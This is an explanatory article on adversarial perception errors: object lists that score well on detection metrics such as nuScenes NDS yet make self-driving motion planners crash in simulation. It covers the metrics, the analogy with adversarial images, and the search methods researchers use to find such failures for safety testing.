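# Adversarial perception errors against motion planners: accurate-looking inputs that make a self-driving car fail

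## How does a self-driving car turn sensor data into a plan, and how is each step scored?

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software steers, accelerates and brakes. Engineers have usually built that software as a chain of modules. One module finds the objects around the car and passes a short list of them, rather than the camera images, to another module that decides how to drive among them. Some newer systems instead train the whole chain as a single network. When the modules are separate, each can have its own test and score.

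In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023), Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues at Five AI, a British autonomous-driving company, constructed object lists that scored almost perfectly on standard perception measures but still led the driving module to crash the car in simulation. They called these lists adversarial perception errors, by analogy with the altered images that fool image classifiers. Such failures are possible because of what the modules pass to one another and what the scores measure.

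### From sensor to brake

Suppose the car being tested, which researchers call the ego vehicle, is travelling along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h), and another car is standing still in its lane 40 metres ahead. The ego vehicle's sensors typically include cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar is a laser scanner that returns a cloud of points with accurate distances. A neural network called a 3D object detector turns the sensor measurements into a set of boxes, each with a position, size, heading and class such as "car" or "pedestrian". BEVFusion, the detector in the Five AI study, combines camera and lidar data and also estimates velocity. For the stationary car, it should output one box about 40 metres ahead, perhaps a few tens of centimetres out of place.

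The detector produces new boxes for each frame but doesn't identify which ones belong to the same car from frame to frame. A tracker links them. Sadeghi and colleagues use a Kalman filter, a standard method for blending a prediction with a noisy measurement. It predicts each known object's position, assuming constant velocity, then pairs predictions with new boxes to keep the total distance between centres small, rejecting any pair more than 2 metres apart. A single detection starts a track, and the tracker deletes any track that goes one second without a match. The stationary car therefore stays on the list if the detector misses it for a frame or two, but not if the detector misses it for more than a second.

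The detector and tracker produce the perceived scene, a list of objects with their positions, headings, sizes and speeds. This list is the motion planner's only source of information about the traffic. The ground truth is the list of objects that are really there. The planner uses the perceived scene to work out a path and a speed, often as a row of target points for the next few seconds, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands. The driving system assembled for *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) uses a PID controller for this last step, a simple feedback rule that corrects for the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. When the stationary car is on the list, the planner lowers the target speed and the controller applies the brake.

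### Two kinds of planner

The Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, began as a model of human motorists. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It later found a second use as a planner, which Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe: a search over the map picks the lanes to follow, the car keeps to their centreline, and the IDM formula sets only the speed. The formula needs the car's own speed v, the gap g to the vehicle in front and the closing speed Δv:

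acceleration = A × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (G/g)²]

G = g₀ + h·v + v·Δv / (2√(A·B))

Here v₀ is the desired speed, A the maximum acceleration and B a comfortable rate of braking. The desired gap, G, is the sum of a standstill distance g₀, the speed multiplied by a time headway h, and an allowance that grows quickly when the car is closing on the one in front. The exponent δ controls how the acceleration decreases near v₀. On an empty road, the last term of the first formula vanishes and the car speeds up towards v₀. As the actual gap shrinks below the desired one, that term becomes dominant and the car brakes.

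Treiber and colleagues give typical values of 0.73 m/s² for A, 1.67 m/s² for B, 1.6 seconds for h and 4 for δ. With these values, a desired speed of 50 km/h and a standstill distance of 2 metres, the desired gap in the example is 63 metres. The actual gap is 40 metres, so the ego vehicle brakes at about 1.3 m/s², slightly more than the 1.25 m/s² that would bring it to rest exactly at the obstacle. If the stationary car is deleted from the list, the same formula makes the ego vehicle accelerate towards it at 0.5 m/s². Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free, but that depends on the gap and closing speed being correct.

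IDM responds only to the vehicle in front. To overtake or turn across oncoming traffic, a planner must choose a path as well as a speed, and one way to do this is constrained optimisation. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (Eiras, Hawasly and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that looks for the best trajectory over the next 8 seconds, in 40 steps of 0.2 seconds. It minimises the weighted sum of penalties for slow progress, straying from a reference path, and harsh acceleration or steering. Safety requirements are hard constraints, which the trajectory must meet however low its penalties are. The car must be physically able to follow the trajectory, stay on the driveable surface, and keep out of the area that any other road user is likely to occupy. The planner represents that area as an ellipse around each vehicle, widened to allow for uncertainty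 about its position.

A solver for problems of this form can fail to converge, or can return a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. Eiras and colleagues therefore solve a simplified, linear version first and use the result as the starting point for the full nonlinear solver. On 4,000 simulated examples, the solver then converged in 97.8% of cases, compared with 96.0% for the best of their simple starting guesses, and it reached better solutions faster. The planner makes a new plan once a second.

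Their tests assumed perfect knowledge of the surrounding traffic. In a real car, the hard constraints apply to the perceived scene, so there is no constraint for a car that the detector misses, and the constraint is in the wrong place if the detector misplaces the car.

### The chain in symbols

Sadeghi and colleagues write s for the true state of the scene at one moment: the position, heading and speed of every road user, along with the raw sensor data. The perception system is a function f, so that f(s) is the perceived scene. The planner is a function π, and its action is π(f(s)). The ego vehicle carries out the action, the traffic moves on, and a new state results. One simulated run from start to end is a rollout:

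τ = [s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …]

where each a is an action. They assume that every step is deterministic, so that the same start and the same perceived scenes always produce the same rollout. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since a tester can fix the behaviour of the other drivers as part of the scenario.

Perception and driving are scored separately. A perception metric m(ŷ, y) compares a whole sequence of perceived scenes, ŷ, with the sequence of true ones, y. Higher is better, and perfect perception scores m(y, y) = 1. A driving rule r(τ) depends on the rollout, and the car breaks the rule when r(τ) is below zero. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error Models* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022), a study of automatic braking, requires the distance to the car in front never to drop below 2 metres. Here r can be the smallest distance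 during the run, minus 2, so one bad instant breaks the rule however well the rest of the drive went. The usual perception metrics take averages instead, and they don't include the planner π.

### Scoring the detector

Testing a detector by itself is quick because it needs only recorded sensor data and labels. Schreier and colleagues computed their detection metrics in around four minutes, while driving a single detector through their benchmark of 36 simulated routes took three days on one graphics card. This difference in time largely explains why developers rely on detection metrics, though these do not necessarily predict safe driving.

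The labels often come from nuScenes, a public dataset that Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues collected in Boston and Singapore (*nuScenes*, 2019). It has 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, which the team picked by hand for dense traffic, rare objects and awkward manoeuvres. The recording cars carried six cameras, five radars and one lidar. Annotators drew a 3D box around every object in two frames per second, called keyframes. The average keyframe contains about 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians. The dataset is still in use, and *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) reports results on its validation portion, which has 150 scenes, 6,019 keyframes and roughly 122,000 objects within scoring range.

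Scoring a detector starts with deciding which of its boxes are correct. Many benchmarks require the detected box and the true box to overlap by a minimum share. Caesar and colleagues instead count a match when the two centres lie within a set distance on the ground, because even a small position error can leave the detected box for a narrow object, such as a pedestrian or a bicycle, with no overlap. A true object with no match is a false negative, and a detected box with no match is a false positive.

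Precision is the share of detected boxes that are right, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds. Suppose ten cars surround the ego vehicle and the detector puts out nine boxes, eight of them right. Precision is 8/9 and recall is 8/10. Each box also has a confidence value, and the tester sets the minimum confidence for a box to count. Lowering this threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Plotting precision against recall for every threshold gives a curve, and average precision (AP) is the area under it. An AP of 1 means the detector found every object with no false alarms. The nuScenes version leaves out the noisy part of the curve, where precision or recall is under 10%, and rescales the rest. It computes AP for matching distances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, then averages over the four distances and ten object classes to get the mean average precision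 (mAP).

Average precision says whether the boxes are there, and only roughly whether they are accurate. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the accuracy:

NDS = 1/10 × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum includes five average errors, which Caesar and colleagues measure on boxes that match a true object to within 2 metres. Translation error is the distance between centres in metres. Scale error is one minus the overlap of the two boxes after aligning them. Orientation error is the difference in heading in radians, velocity error is in metres per second, and attribute error is the share of wrong labels for attributes such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Finding objects and describing them each account for half of the score. The winner of the 2019 nuScenes detection challenge had an mAP of 0.528 and errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.38, 0.25 and 0.14, which gives an NDS of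 0.63. Each error can lower the score by at most 0.1, and an average misplacement of 20 centimetres lowers it by 0.02. Sadeghi and colleagues score only cars and set the attribute error to zero, so their experiments always give full marks for attributes.

NDS takes no account of when the misses happen. Eight misses scattered over a drive cost about as much as eight in a row, although a tracker will bridge the scattered ones and lose the car in the other case. Sadeghi and colleagues therefore also use a variant, NDS-t:

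NDS-t = [NDS + (1 − longest missed fraction)] / 2

The longest missed fraction is the longest unbroken stretch for which the detector misses any one object, as a share of the time that object is present. If a car is in view for 20 seconds and the detector misses it for 2 seconds in a row, or four keyframes, the fraction is 0.1 and the penalty is 0.05. If the four missed keyframes are spread out so that no two are consecutive, the penalty falls to about 0.013. Caesar and colleagues had a similar concern when they proposed a tracking metric based on the longest gap in each track, but their metric averages these gaps over all objects, while NDS-t uses only the worst one.

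Neither average precision nor NDS depends on where an object is relative to the ego vehicle's path. Objects are scored only within a distance limit, which the settings in d3d, a software library that loads the dataset, put at 50 metres for cars and 40 for pedestrians. Within that limit, missing a car parked at the far edge of the scene lowers the score as much as missing the one straight ahead. As Schreier and colleagues observe, average precision gives all objects equal importance, and NDS inherits this. An object from a rare class does weigh more, since the average runs over classes, but this weighting is unrelated to danger. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) argue in *PEM* that a perception error is critical only if it leads to unsafe behaviour, which also depends on the planner. One planner may handle phantom objects well and wrong class labels badly, while another may do the reverse.

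### Testing the whole car

Testing how a planner responds to a flawed object list requires letting it drive, usually in a simulator. Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) released CARLA, an open-source simulator that renders towns with traffic, pedestrians and weather. It also reports collisions and the exact position and bounding box of every moving object, so testers don't have to label the ground truth by hand. They can stage events that would be too dangerous on a road, such as a child running out in front of the car.

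Tests of planners can be open-loop or closed-loop. In a fully open-loop test, a recorded drive replays regardless of the plan, and the tester measures how far the planned path is from the one the human driver took. In a closed-loop test, the car goes where the planner sends it, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Dauner and colleagues found that the two kinds of test can rank planners in opposite orders. On nuPlan, a benchmark made from 1,300 hours of recorded driving, IDM scored 38 out of 100 in open loop and 76 in closed loop, while a small network that predicts the human driver's path scored 86 in open loop and 50 in closed loop. The network's small errors accumulated, and in one example the car left the road. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, cautions that IDM may have an unfair advantage when the simulated traffic also runs on a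 version of IDM. This cannot fully explain the result, because in the runs that produced the closed-loop scores of 76 and 50, the other vehicles only repeated their recorded movements.

The Five AI experiments fall between the two forms. Sadeghi and colleagues compute the other vehicles' movements once and keep them fixed, but the ego vehicle replans and moves according to what it perceives. They call this open-loop, but in Dauner and colleagues' terms it would be closed-loop testing with non-reactive traffic. It takes much less computation than running the full simulator each time, and they saw very little difference between the two methods' results in their scenarios, where the vehicles interact little.

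A simulator's rendered images do not look like real ones, so a detector may make different mistakes on them than it would on the road. A perception error model (PEM) avoids this problem by leaving out the sensors. It takes the true scene and returns a perceived scene with the kinds of mistakes the real detector would make. To train one, researchers run the detector on a labelled dataset of real recordings and pair each true object with the detector's output for it, if there is any. A small neural network then learns to predict that output from a few facts about the object, such as its position, its class and how much of it is hidden. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained their network on 37,498 labelled obstacles to predict the probability that a camera-based detector would find each one. The Five AI model imitates the BEVFusion detector on the nuScenes dataset, and it predicts both the probability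 of a detection and a distribution for the error in position.

Once trained, such a model can generate plausible mistakes for a simulated drive and estimate how likely a given set of mistakes is. Both uses are limited by what the model leaves out. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that a model that starts from one real obstacle at a time cannot produce false positives, and that their labels omit weather, time of day and reflections from the road surface, all of which affect a real detector.

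## What is an adversarial perception error, and how like an adversarial image is it?

Researchers who claim that a car can crash even when its object list is almost perfect have to define "almost perfect". Sadeghi and colleagues do this by framing the idea as an optimisation problem.

### The definition

Take one scenario, one planner π, one perception metric m and one driving rule r. For any score α between 0 and 1, collect every perceived sequence that scores above it:

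Y(α) = {ŷ : m(ŷ, y) > α}

Feeding each of these sequences to the planner gives a set of rollouts, T(α). The task is then to

maximise α such that min r(τ) < 0, over all τ in T(α)

The minimum picks out the worst rollout in the set. If it is below zero, at least one sequence scoring above α makes the car break the rule. Raising α removes the lower-scoring sequences, until only those that the planner can cope with are left. Call the turning point α*. An adversarial attack, in the strict sense, is a failing sequence at that maximum. (The formula asks for a score above α, while the prose of the paper has "at least α". Nothing important depends on the difference.)

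If α* were 0.6, every sequence scoring above 0.6 would be safe in that scenario, and a developer could treat such a score as a guarantee of safety. If α* is 0.98, only a score above 0.98 guarantees safety, so the metric is of little use as a guarantee. Changing the planner, scenario, metric or rule can change α*. The definition also assumes that the planner passes when perception is perfect. Otherwise the true scene, which scores 1, would be a failing input, and perception errors would not be the cause of the crash.

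Nobody can compute α* exactly, because that would mean trying every possible perceived sequence. In one of the Five AI lane-following runs, the detector had 465 chances to find or miss a car. That allows 2⁴⁶⁵, or about 10¹⁴⁰, patterns of hits and misses, even before counting position errors, which vary continuously. If a search finds a failing sequence that scores 0.9, then α* is at least 0.9, but the search may have missed a higher-scoring one, so every published value is a lower bound.

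A search that finds only low-scoring failures does not show that the planner is safe at higher scores. In Five AI's lane-following scenario, a search for the highest NDS ended at 0.81. Another search in the same scenario ignored NDS and maximised how likely the errors were under the perception error model, and it found a failing sequence with an NDS of 0.84. Both searches could shift, turn or delete a car, but not add a phantom one. Allowing more kinds of error could raise α* but never lower it.

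### Adversarial images

The word "adversarial" comes from research on image classifiers, neural networks that assign a label to a picture. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture x that a network f classified correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

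Here ‖r‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The exact answer is hard to compute for a neural network, so they approximated it by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the weight to find a small change that still flipped the label. This worked for every network and every picture they tried. In one set of examples, the network labelled every altered picture "ostrich", although the average distortion was 0.0065 on the scale from 0 to 1. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) sums up the finding that, on some datasets, the human eye could not distinguish the altered pictures from the originals.

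The size of the change cannot explain why adversarial images fool a classifier. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to handwritten digits that a person could hardly read them, and the classifier still got 51% right. Tailored changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around a picture rarely finds. Between 2% and 87% of the examples built for one digit classifier also fooled another, depending on the pair.

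The problem has persisted, and *Position* (2025), a critical review of the field, describes progress as slow even on small perturbations, which it calls a "toy" problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) is one of the more recent attempts to understand the problem.

### Matching the parts

| Adversarial image | Adversarial perception error |
|---|---|
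| Image classifier | Motion planner |
| Original picture | Sequence of true scenes |
| Altered picture | Sequence of perceived scenes |
| Small pixel distance | High perception score |
| Wrong class | Broken driving rule |

Szegedy and colleagues minimize the distance while keeping the class wrong, and Sadeghi and colleagues solve the same kind of mathematical problem when they maximize the score while keeping the rule broken. The Five AI search strategy also comes from a method for attacking image classifiers.

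Neither of the Five AI planners, IDM and the constrained optimiser, is a neural network, but this doesn't weaken the comparison, because adversarial inputs aren't unique to neural networks. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that hand-written classification rules can have them too, and so can people, who can be fooled by camouflage.

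### Where the analogy strains

Anyone can check whether a change to a picture is small by looking at it, but for object lists the only check built into the definition is the metric. Image researchers also use a formula, though, and it is a poor measure of what people notice. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a whole picture by one pixel is a subtle change to a person but usually a large one in pixel distance. Some definitions also don't require the change to be invisible. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) rejects that requirement because it would rule out adversarial examples for humans by definition. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, requires only similarity to the original, for instance by some distance metric, and adds that the changes are often imperceptible.

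Still, image researchers can check by eye when the formula looks wrong, and a list of boxes has no equally natural check. Standard metrics such as NDS treat all errors equally, a complaint repeated in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026). A planner that fails on a high-scoring sequence may therefore be fragile, or the metric may be too forgiving. Sadeghi and colleagues accept this, saying that if people look at one of their high-scoring examples and judge the perception to be poor, the example has exposed a serious limitation of the metric.

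Another difference is that a classifier receives one picture and gives one answer, whereas a planner receives a sequence of inputs, and each of its actions changes what comes next. Suppose the object list omits the stationary car of the earlier example for one second. The ego vehicle speeds up from 10 to 10.5 m/s when it should have slowed to about 8.7 m/s. By the time the car reappears on the list, stopping in time takes a deceleration of 1.9 m/s² instead of 1.2 m/s². Even if the list is perfect from then on, the ego vehicle is in a worse situation. An adversarial image can be compared with a fixed original, but a drive has no fixed original because earlier errors change the true scenes that follow. The metric compares each perceived scene with the true scene at that moment, so it does not count those changes as error.

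A more serious difference is where the error enters. An adversarial image is a complete input that makes the network fail when fed to it. Sadeghi and colleagues instead edit the object list directly, between the detector and the planner. They do not produce a camera image or a lidar scan that would make a real detector output that list. The formal definition also allows ŷ to be any sequence with a high enough score, even if the perception system f could never generate it. The result therefore shows only that the car would crash if the planner received this list.

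In *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017) tried to close this gap for a simpler system, an automatic brake that relies on an image classifier. They first analysed the brake with a classifier that is always right and one that is always wrong, to find situations where a perception mistake could matter. Then they searched for pictures from those situations that the real classifier got wrong, and checked whether each mistake led to a violation in the complete system. The 2023 study did no similar search for pictures.

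In *EMPERROR*, Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024) keep the term "adversarial perception errors" but replace the score with plausibility. Their model learns the error patterns of a particular detector and represents each pattern by a set of normally distributed hidden variables. The search may move each variable only a limited number of standard deviations from its mean. For the detector BEVFormer, the most typical error pattern led to a planned collision in 3.36% of scenes. Searching within one standard deviation raised this to 4.47%, and within three to 6.20%. "Small" now means "not unusual for this detector", which is closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, though it depends on how well the model imitates the detector. They don't produce sensor data either, and they test single three-second plans, so their collision rates don't include the effects of the feedback described above.

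Despite the name, an adversarial perception error need not involve an adversary. Gilmer and colleagues adopt a definition of adversarial examples that requires an attacker to have designed the input intentionally. The Five AI definition is based only on a score and a rule, so one of these lists would also qualify if a detector happened to output it during ordinary driving. Sadeghi and colleagues present their search as a tool for developers and compare it to fuzzing, which means feeding a program many odd inputs to expose its bugs. Whether anyone could cause such errors deliberately is a separate question.

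### Neighbouring problems

Unlike an attack on a detector, which aims to make perception bad, an adversarial perception error leaves perception good, at least by the metric. The car can also drive well when perception is poor, the reverse of the Five AI result. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) tested stop signs altered to escape detection. The most effective alteration had a success rate of about 71% against the detector alone. But when the measured detection rates were put into a simulated driving system, the car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks worked poorly at the distances that mattered, and the tracker always registered the sign before the car had to brake.

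Other researchers search for dangerous traffic by changing how the surrounding vehicles move, whereas the Five AI work by Sadeghi and colleagues changes only the list of objects the planner receives. In *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, Rempe, Philion and colleagues alter the vehicles' movements until the planner has a collision, looking for failures that occur even with perfect perception. Some of the resulting situations might be impossible to survive, so they also search for a path that avoids the crash and discard the scenario if they find none. Adversarial perception errors need no such filter, because the planner has already driven the same scenario safely with a correct list. Searches for dangerous traffic don't always assume perfect perception. In *AdvSim*, Wang, Pun and colleagues also alter the movements of other vehicles, but they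 then simulate the lidar data to match and run the complete driving system, including the detector.

Engineers also test driving software by deliberately corrupting it, which is called fault injection. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) describes a tool that can replace the outputs of randomly chosen modules with their minimum or maximum values. It can also use a statistical model of the system to select the faults most likely to cause a safety violation. The second mode is a directed search, like that of Sadeghi and colleagues, but neither mode requires the corrupted output to stay close to the truth. An injected fault can therefore be very inaccurate as a perception error, such as a perceived speed stuck at its maximum.

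Most perception failures are cases of poor detection. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) reports a simulated crash in which Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, detected a pedestrian only 45% of the time in the four seconds before the collision. Detection became steady half a second before impact, which was too late to prevent the crash.

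The boundary is not always so clear. An early stage of the Five AI search in the lane-following scenario produced a sequence with 172 misses and 293 correct detections, a miss rate of 37%. Most people would call that a perception failure, yet its NDS was 0.79. The remaining boxes were exactly right, so the sequence earned full marks for accuracy, which is half of the score. The other half is average precision. Recall was 0.63, and the metric drops the lowest tenth of the recall range and rescales the rest, so average precision was (0.63 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.59. The total is therefore 0.5 + 0.59/2 ≈ 0.79.

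By the strict definition this sequence is not an adversarial attack, since failing sequences with scores of 0.81 and 0.84 exist for the same scenario. But nobody knows the highest score a failing sequence can reach there, and Sadeghi and colleagues still list this one among their adversarial perception errors. A developer who regards any score above 0.75 as good would have to agree, but one who insists on 0.9 would not. The definition ranks failing sequences without setting a minimum score, so applying it requires an outside standard for what counts as high. Sadeghi and colleagues use the range of scores that their real detector achieves on recorded drives.

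## How are such errors constructed?

Random errors are a poor source of failing sequences, which a tester needs in order to learn how high such a sequence can score. Before their search began, Sadeghi and colleagues adjusted the settings of their driving system until it completed every scenario without a collision under 100 random draws from their perception error model. They then started with an object list bad enough to make the car crash and improved it for as long as the car still crashed. Hanselmann and colleagues instead started with a detector's typical mistakes and pushed them towards causing a crash.

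### The Boundary Attack

The idea of starting from failure comes from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017). Most earlier attacks on image classifiers needed the network's gradients (how each pixel affects the output), its confidence scores, or a substitute network trained on similar data. Brendel and colleagues wanted an attack that needs only the network's final answer, because outsiders can rarely see more than that. They give self-driving cars as one example of such a system.

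Their Boundary Attack starts with a picture of random noise, which the classifier naturally doesn't recognise as the original picture, o. It then repeats two moves:

1. Change the noisy picture slightly in a random direction, keeping its distance from o the same. Undo the change if the classifier now gives the correct label.
2. Move the picture a small part of the way towards o. Undo this move, too, if the label becomes correct.

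Every picture the search keeps is therefore misclassified, and the pictures get closer and closer to o. Soon they lie near the boundary where the classifier's answer changes, and the sideways moves let the search follow that boundary to places nearer to o. The attack also adjusts its step sizes. If about half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, the boundary is roughly flat at that scale and the step is a good size, but if far fewer do, the step is too big. The attack ends when the inward steps have shrunk almost to zero.

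This takes many guesses. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the attack called the network about 1.2 million times per picture, while the gradient-based attack DeepFool needed 7 forward passes and 37 backward ones. The changes it found were nearly as small as DeepFool's, with a median squared change per pixel of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ compared with 0.75 × 10⁻⁷. Later attacks of the same type, such as *ADBA* (2024), are designed to use far fewer calls. Ten runs on one picture led to two different results at similar distances from the original, so a single run doesn't necessarily find the smallest possible change.

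The method suits planners because it needs no gradients and its test for failure can be any yes-or-no criterion, including whether the car crashed.

Starting from perfect perception instead would not work if the search checks only whether the car broke the driving rule. The true scene already has a score of 1, so no step can raise it, and the planner tolerates small errors, so hardly any step breaks the rule. The search would reject nearly every step, and the rejections would not indicate which direction to try. A driving rule can also measure how close the car came to a collision. A search that uses this distance can start from good perception, because the distance distinguishes a near miss from a wide one. EMPERROR, the method of Hanselmann and colleagues, relies on this.

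### Describing an error

Sadeghi and colleagues describe the error for each object at each moment by three parameters:

- x, a shift in position
- φ, a shift in heading
- fn, a switch that removes the object from the list

A function I applies the errors e to the true scenes, which gives the perceived sequence:

ŷ = [I(s₀, e₀), I(s₁, e₁), …]

If a stationary car is 40 metres ahead, a forward shift of half a metre puts it at 40.5 metres in the list, and switching on fn removes it from the list. Because the errors are offsets from the truth, the search can reapply them in a new rollout where the ego vehicle has moved differently.

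Every object keeps its true size and speed, so the scale and velocity terms of NDS are always perfect. Together with the attribute term, they guarantee 0.3 of the total score.

The parameters also cannot create phantom objects, although these can make collisions more likely. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2025) tested six kinds of error in simulated drives across an intersection without traffic lights. Phantom objects were among the errors that significantly raised the odds of a collision.

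The tracker can partly fill this gap. If a car's box jumps 3 metres, too far for the tracker to match it, the planner may receive two cars for up to a second, one at the new position and one where the tracker still predicts the car to be, based on its earlier positions.

### Deleting one object at a time

The first part of the Five AI method, the heuristic search, looks for a crude failure as quickly as possible. Its basis is the intuition that a planner that receives no objects will very probably crash, and that detecting more objects for more of the time improves the score. The search has four steps:

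1. Simulate the drive once for each object, with that object missing from the list throughout.
2. Keep the objects whose absence makes the ego vehicle break the rule.
3. For each of them, find the latest moment at which the deletion can start and still cause a failure.
4. With that start fixed, find the earliest moment at which the deletion can end.

(The paper's formula for the deleted segment has this reversed, with the object missing outside the segment and present inside it. The search makes sense only as the prose of the paper describes it.)

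Steps 3 and 4 use bisection, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the interval and keeps the half in which the outcome changes from crash to no crash. Sadeghi and colleagues allow at most three halvings for each endpoint.

Suppose a drive lasts 20 seconds, and the ego vehicle crashes only if the car ahead is missing for the entire time from 14 to 16 seconds. The tester does not know this. Deleting the car from 10 seconds onwards causes a crash, deleting it from 15 seconds doesn't, and deleting it from 12.5 seconds does. After these three halvings, the latest start that still causes a crash must lie between 12.5 and 15 seconds, and the search uses 12.5, the last value that caused one. It then looks for the end between 12.5 and 20 seconds. Ending the deletion at 16.25 seconds still causes a crash, while ending it at about 14.4 or 15.3 seconds doesn't. The resulting deletion, from 12.5 to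 16.25 seconds, lasts 3.75 seconds when 2 would have been enough, so the next phase has plenty of room to improve it.

Bisection relies on a longer deletion being at least as dangerous as a shorter one, which isn't always true. For example, in a left turn across the path of an oncoming car, a planner that never receives the oncoming car may turn at once and clear the junction before the car arrives. If the car disappears from the list halfway through the approach, the same planner may stop waiting and turn into its path. The search would discard that car at step 2, because deleting it for the whole drive causes no crash.

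Testing one object at a time can also miss objects whose effects overlap. *Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for a braking controller. If two objects each justify hard braking, removing either one changes nothing, although removing both may. Similarly, if two oncoming cars are side by side and either alone would hold up a left turn, the Five AI search would exclude both. This hardly matters in scenarios with few other vehicles, but it could in dense city traffic.

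Pham Cong and colleagues also show how a tester might look for dangerous phantoms. They place a hypothetical object at each point of a grid in front of the car, one at a time, and record where it would change the planner's action. They use this map to decide which parts of a camera image to examine more closely, but it would also show where a false positive could make a car brake unnecessarily. The map has a similar weakness, because with some planners, objects that don't change the action individually can change it together.

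### Putting the detections back

The second part, the random search, starts from the crude failure and takes 40 steps to improve its score. Each step goes as follows:

1. Draw 100 proposals. Each one picks a random stretch of the deleted track and puts the object back on the list, shifted in a random direction by 0 to 5 metres and with random heading noise (a standard deviation of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees).
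2. Score all 100 proposals against the true scenes from the previous rollout, which requires no new simulation.
3. If any of them beats the current score, choose one of the better ones at random and simulate the drive with it.
4. If the ego vehicle still breaks the rule, keep the proposal and recompute its score on the new rollout. Otherwise return to the earlier errors.

In the example, one proposal might restore the car from 12.6 to 13.9 seconds, shifted by 30 centimetres. The score rises, and the crash still happens because it didn't depend on the car being missing during that time. The search therefore keeps the change. Another proposal might restore the car almost perfectly from 14.5 to 15.5 seconds. This also raises the score, but the ego vehicle brakes in time, so the search rejects it. A third might restore the car for that same second but place it 90 centimetres too far away. If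 the planner then brakes slightly too late, the crash still happens and the score can still rise. The search thus replaces missed detections with misplaced ones, which lower the score less.

The scoring screens out many of the proposals. Since shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 5 metres, about 10% of the boxes move less than 0.5 metres and count as correct at all four matching distances in NDS. About 20% move more than 4 metres and match nothing, so the object still counts as missed and the box adds a false positive.

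The search chooses at random among the improvements instead of taking the best one. This is because the proposals with the highest scores tend to restore the most of the track with the least noise, and these are also the most likely to prevent the crash.

Simulation is the most computationally demanding part of the procedure, but the method needs little of it. Forty steps produce 4,000 proposals but require at most 41 rollouts, including the initial one. In a scene with three other vehicles, one of which matters, the heuristic search adds one rollout with perfect perception, three for deletions and six for bisection tests, for a total of about 51. The heuristic search does not use the perception metric, and the random search uses it only to compare proposals. A tester can therefore replace NDS with NDS-t, or with the likelihood under a perception error model, without changing the rest of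 the method.

This search is less thorough than the Boundary Attack because it has no sideways moves along the boundary and doesn't tune its step sizes. Once no proposal both raises the score and preserves the crash, the search is stuck, even if a higher-scoring failure exists elsewhere. Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that the random search doesn't always improve on the heuristic one, and in one scenario the NDS was still 0.94, to two decimal places, after 40 steps. The proposals also change only the object whose deletion caused the crash, so every other road user is still perceived perfectly. This perfect perception raises the score too, but it follows from the search's design and isn't a finding about planners.

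### EMPERROR: a model of one detector's mistakes

Five AI's perception error model considers each object separately. Hanselmann and colleagues, at Mercedes-Benz and the University of Tübingen, counter that real detectors make joint mistakes. A camera-based detector often reports the same car twice, at different depths along the line of sight. In a row of parked cars, the errors in their headings may be related.

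EMPERROR, short for "empirical error", is a neural network that reproduces such patterns for a particular detector. It takes the true objects and a map of the scene as input and outputs a list of boxes like the detector's own, with a confidence value for each object class.

The network represents each real object as a vector and adds 128 vectors that correspond to no real object. These extra vectors allow it to produce false positives. The network is a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly adjusts each vector using all the others, and this one also uses the map. The error for one car can therefore depend on the car parked beside it.

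The variation in the detector's mistakes comes from a set of hidden variables, z, with 32 numbers in each vector. The network's prior encoder uses the true scene to assign each number a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The decoder then converts the scene and a value of z into a list of boxes, and the same z always gives the same list. Setting every number to its mean gives the most typical error pattern, and drawing the numbers at random gives other plausible patterns.

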